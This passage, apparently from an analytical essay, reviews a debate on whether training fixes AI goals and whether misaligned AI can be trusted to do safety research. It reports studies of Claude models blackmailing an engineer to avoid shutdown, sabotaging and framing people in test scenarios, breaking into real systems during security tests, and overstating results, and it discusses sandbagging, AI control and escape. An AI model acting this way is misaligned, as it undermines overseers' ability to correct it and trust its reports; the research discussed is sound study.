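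A related exchange concerned goals that point to a concept the AI refines as it learns. One participant replied that behavioral training cannot ensure that an AI ends up with such a goal, because it could turn out in so many other ways. Developers would need to find the part of the network that does the planning, find the right concept, and aim the planning at it. Another participant was more hopeful, because theoretical work suggests that systems able to cope with varied conditions must learn roughly the same causal model of the world. Developers may therefore be able to find the right concepts in a form that is easy to edit. This is a claim about what training favors, so it is more useful against premise 4 than a general hope that things will work out. But it concerns what the AI knows, and an AI can understand what people want without having that as its goal.

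Another commenter proposed selecting goals from what the model has already learned instead of defining them through behavior. The reply was that this would be much better, but would need "really insanely good interpretability" and a way of specifying goals that would still work when the AI searched for loopholes.

Interpretability had become useful by the end of 2026 but had not reached that standard. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.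 The team changed its priorities partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs reveals less.

Lindsey was not assessing Barnett and Gillen's argument, but the update is relevant to this exchange. The commenter was right that imperfect tools could be worth having. But Gillen was asking for a test of whether an AI has the intended goal, and a monitor that sometimes catches bad intentions is still far from that.

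### What training favored in practice

Three other publications from 2026 give some idea of what training favors, although none was designed to test the post. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In most experiments, they further trained older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the models misbehaved in scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

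The average rate was 22% at first. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant also resisted but was more likely to reason openly about its ethics and values. Training on the best of these lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, so good choices alone did not determine how the model would behave later, as one would expect if training underspecifies the goal. But the explanations were also part of the assistant's visible output, so richer behavioral training achieved much of what the plainer training had not, without anyone looking inside the model.

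Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a smaller set in which users described their own dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test had improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have missed.

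The likely cause was that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that let a model act for itself. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude faced a dramatic scenario with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

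These results count against treating all the goals in *G* as equally likely, because what filled the gap came largely from human writing, and developers could shift it with more writing. The results count less against the claim that developers cannot foresee where the gaps are, because Anthropic found this one only by testing models it had already trained. A low rate of blackmail in fictional scenarios also doesn't show what goal is behind the good behavior. Lindsey is less encouraging about alignment training in general, saying that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

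In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closer to measuring what a model is trying to do. Normally a model's grader and its users want much the same thing, so good behavior doesn't show which of them the model is trying to please. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more.

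This result supports premise 4 better than another possible mechanism would, because it shows training pushing in an unintended direction. However, it concerns only flawed rewards, not false beliefs or outer shells. The run also included no safety training, so the result doesn't show what goals a finished model would have.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined the motives behind four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, and found no attempt at concealment in these cases. This recklessness is misalignment in Barnett and Gillen's sense, which includes missing constraints, but it is not evidence of a hidden goal. The incidents also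 show how hard it is to separate a model's beliefs from its values. A model that would never knowingly attack a real company, but too readily believes it is in a simulation, could have done the same thing as a model that doesn't much care whether the company is real.

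## Can useful safety research be obtained anyway?

Many safety researchers hope to avoid the dispute about goals by having AI at roughly human level do most of the safety research before anyone builds something much stronger. If this works, it may matter less whether capable systems have one stable goal or whether training can set that goal. Most of this research would use prosaic methods, which extend current machine learning and need no new theory of agents.

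*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one plan for automating safety research. Developers would build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, then confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents would help gather evidence that each new generation is safe, and people would hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for automation on the grounds that capability research will be automated anyway and safety is already neglected by comparison. But the same essay calls it a bad plan to just ask an AI to "do alignment research".

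Barnett and Gillen think that plans to get useful safety research from misaligned AI rest on two hopes: that an AI trained on useful research will keep doing it, and that sabotage or escape will be much harder for the AI than helping. They doubt both. Training can reward a proof or a well-specified algorithm fairly reliably, but choosing a research direction involves many small decisions that take a lot of effort to check. They expect escape to be "incredibly difficult", but not clearly more difficult than the research itself. They don't oppose trying to control misaligned AI, and they want as many layers of security as possible if people build it.

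### Eight minutes per request

Their worked example is an assistant that does four hours of research per request. A researcher who works a 12-hour day and wants a 30-fold speed-up needs 360 hours of output, which means 90 requests a day, or one every eight minutes.

The time a researcher has for each request does not depend on the length of the working day. If each request produces *h* hours of work and the speed-up is *s*, the researcher has 60*h*/*s* minutes per request. Longer requests leave more time for each result but also produce more to read. At a 30-fold speed-up, the researcher has two minutes for every hour of work, however long the request. At a fivefold speed-up, the four-hour assistant would leave 48 minutes per request, and for many results that is enough time for a fairly careful look.

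So a researcher can't get the full speed-up while following the work closely. This is true even if the assistant is honest, but a researcher who knew it was honest could rely on its summaries. The example therefore shows that the plan requires trust, but the claim that the AI would abuse that trust depends on the earlier argument that training doesn't fully determine the AI's goals.

The arithmetic also assumes that the AI does all the research, that one person supervises it, and that checking a result means understanding it. Five people sharing the 90 requests would have 40 minutes for each, though the speed-up per person would be only sixfold. The last assumption matters more, because some results are much easier to check than to find. Barnett and Gillen mention a proof that would take a person 12 hours. After the first four-hour request, the supervisor has only a fragment and can't tell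 whether the AI is really working on the proof. But once a proof is finished and written in a formal language, a computer can check it without anyone needing to understand the argument.

The argument also depends heavily on assuming a 30-fold speed-up, which means the AI does about 97% of the research. A fivefold speed-up would help greatly if there were decades to spare, but Barnett and Gillen expect a less careful group to deploy dangerous AI before a slower project finishes.

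### Trusted data and early warnings

The commenter who went through the post section by section probably disagreed most with this part. They preferred the arguments of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on AI control, or getting useful work out of AI safely even if it is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would not cooperate, they asked, "what the hell else is it going to do?" They argued that it would have to do well on everything people could check and then fail on the hard problems, and that it might not know which problems were which.

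They described an AI that has trained on scientific results from January to March and then has to do research at the level of June. It can't tell whether people already have the answers for April or June. A human team stuck on an island would have the same trouble distinguishing recent discoveries on the mainland from work just beyond them. Gillen agreed about work just beyond the frontier, but thought alignment needs research much further out, where the team could be almost certain that nobody on the mainland had the answer.

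The commenter also disagreed about where the training data would come from. Barnett and Gillen had written that developers would need plenty of human research in the same field. The commenter replied that good generalization from other fields could replace this, and that other AIs could produce the data "as long as we trust it". Gillen answered that this seemed to assume a solution to the problem. The commenter then made the proposal more concrete. One model would do some research, people would check it carefully with the best available tools, and the checked research would become training data for the next model.

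This answers the charge of circularity, because the trust comes from the checking and not from the model. But it brings back the problem of the eight minutes, because checking takes human time. Gillen pointed out that this alone might keep the speed-up below thirtyfold. Gillen also thought that people helped by a human-level AI might judge adversarial research about 20% more accurately than a team of humans trying very hard, which was "so far from being enough".

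The commenter also hoped to rely more on generalization, meaning training that needs less data. One example was "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model that then outperforms it. Gillen read the published result as showing that a model with good prior knowledge can overcome errors in its labels. This helps somewhat when the supervisor is merely mistaken, but Gillen didn't think it was very relevant to a model that has its own reasons for not doing the work.

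Finally, the commenter expected many of these problems to give substantial warning, "if we're not being totally idiots". Gillen expected the warnings to be ambiguous and the problems to look fixable, while competition pushed developers to carry on. The commenter agreed that ambiguity would likely be a major problem, but thought developers could sometimes resolve it by running a suspicious action in a safe setting to see its effects. The cases in which Claude models broke into real systems were similarly ambiguous, because it is hard to separate the models' beliefs from their values.

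### Twenty PhD students

Gillen traced much of the disagreement to two questions from an earlier conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. One was whether 20 PhD students would be very useful without a lot of expert supervision if they had incentives to look as if they were doing checkable research while making no real progress on a particular hard problem. Gillen thought the students would succeed in looking good while being no use, and that more intelligent agents would do this more easily.

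The commenter thought the analogy was strained because nobody can retrain a student's brain on whatever data they like. A supervisor who catches a student stalling can only threaten or dismiss the student, whereas a developer can change the model and run it again thousands of times. But the developer has to recognize stalling to train against it, and Gillen chose the case where stalling is hardest to recognize.

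Gillen conceded that formal theorem-proving would be much easier to incentivize properly, and was talking about the "least-easily-checkable 20% of useful research". Even that share would severely limit the speed-up. Suppose it takes up 20% of researchers' time and people keep doing it at their present speed, while AI does everything else instantly. The whole project then goes five times as fast, and making the AI better at the checkable part can't speed it up further. A 30-fold speed-up would require people to do no more than about 3% of the work unaided. On these assumptions, the plan could miss its target, as Gillen argues, and still be well worth doing, as the optimists argue.

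The other question was how few examples training would need. If a few hundred carefully checked examples of good research were enough to teach an AI to do more of it, the effort of checking would hardly matter. Gillen doubted that so few would be enough, because reinforcement learning on long tasks was not very data-efficient at the time. A misaligned AI might also avoid showing an ability during training, so the trainers could not reward it.

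### The exchange about the AI Scientist

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who is interested in automating safety research, made a more optimistic case in the comments on Gillen's short post about the simulator belief. Cirstea argued that what happens at superhuman level is largely irrelevant if people can first get a lot of human-level safety research out of AI. Cirstea's main example was the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that uses language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers.

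Gillen found this step unlikely, arguing that the AI Scientist was easy to direct because it had little goal-directedness and that a system able to do real research would have more. Gillen's mind might change if models stayed at exactly the level of human researchers for more than 24 months, which would give people time to experiment. Even then, Gillen expected about as much progress as if all the graduates of MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, were told to "solve alignment properly" and given a year. Gillen predicted that people would complain about slow progress and make the models smarter.

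Cirstea replied that quantity could make up for quality. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had estimated that the developer of a model in 2030 could run enough copies to do as much work as 1.8 million people do in a year (range: 0.4 to 10 million). If the copies think five times as fast as people, this would take them 2.4 months. Cirstea was optimistic about what that much work could achieve at the level of a MATS graduate, with each result building on earlier ones.

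Gillen saw two possibilities. The copies might be a small civilization of agents with their own goals. They would then need to be persuaded to solve someone else's problem, and would gain 60,000 lifetimes' worth of skills while working on it. Or they might be good only at well-defined tasks, in which case the few people able to direct the research would be the bottleneck and the speed-up would be moderate. Cirstea was also somewhat worried about that bottleneck, but expected people mostly to review work with AI help rather than set every direction themselves.

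The 1.8 million years measure labor, so they don't do much to answer this. A million researchers can try a million ideas, but someone or something has to pick out the good ones. Having that many researchers is a huge advantage when each idea can be scored easily and reliably, but otherwise it mostly adds to the number of ideas that have to be judged.

A third participant, who had spent about a month trying to get intellectual work out of AI systems, dismissed papers of the AI Scientist's quality as "absolutely useless". Another thought that elaborate arrangements of prompts could not make up for the underlying model's lack of research taste. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, the AI Scientist's own AI reviewer seems to have accepted only one of its eighty papers. Cirstea didn't expect anything revolutionary from that version either, but predicted that within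 three years AI would reach at least human level in the most important parts of machine learning and prosaic alignment research, especially where good feedback was easy to get.

### Automated research by the end of 2026

Cirstea later pointed to a paper by Sakana's system that had passed human peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One reply called it "a very low-quality paper". The system had trained a small network to do arithmetic and proposed an extra training penalty to help it combine operations. The penalty in the code differed from the one described in the paper, a discrepancy that anyone reviewing only the text would have missed.

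AI has done better where there was a metric to improve. *Takes on automating alignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models worked repeatedly on one alignment task and outperformed human researchers. The essay adds that humans might have done better than the models if they had run as many experiments. That is a fair point about skill, but a large part of the purpose of automation is to run more experiments.

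AI models did worse on more open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Epoch reported that, after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Similarly, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

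Cirstea had written that tests of automated AI research should be a decent guide to when AI could take over large parts of prosaic safety research. By that standard, these results are evidence against the hope that AI could already do so in 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2027, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models by the end of 2026. The results also don't support Gillen's picture of an AI that could do the work but would rather not, because the simplest explanation for them is that the models weren't good enough.

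The overstated write-ups are more worrying. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt complained that current models, mainly Anthropic's, do sloppy work and oversell it. He often gives them very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, which probably makes the problem more common and easier to see. A commenter who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" pushed back somewhat but did not dispute any particular claim. The 20 PhD students were supposed to be stalling on purpose, but a model that has merely learned to make its work look finished could waste a supervisor's eight minutes just as well without intending to.

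The strongest evidence for the optimists is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, since Barnett and Gillen counted even Fermat's Last Theorem as a hard task. The proof ran to 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read at eight minutes per request. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People need to check that a formal proof states the right theorem, and computers can check the rest.

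Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so Claude did not work autonomously. But a plan for safety research doesn't need full autonomy, and one expert working with an AI is close to what the optimists propose. It is harder to say how much of alignment could be done this way. Barnett and Gillen expect it to need new mathematics, large experiments and a lot of engineering, and the proof is encouraging mainly about the mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a definition of "safe" describes what people want. Choosing that definition is probably part of the 20% that worried Gillen.

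Gillen did not mention any of this evidence in his later review of the post. He noted that control had become a popular area of research but said it still looked "largely a waste of time". He added that he did not know whether, or where, he and Barnett had gone wrong in this part of the argument.
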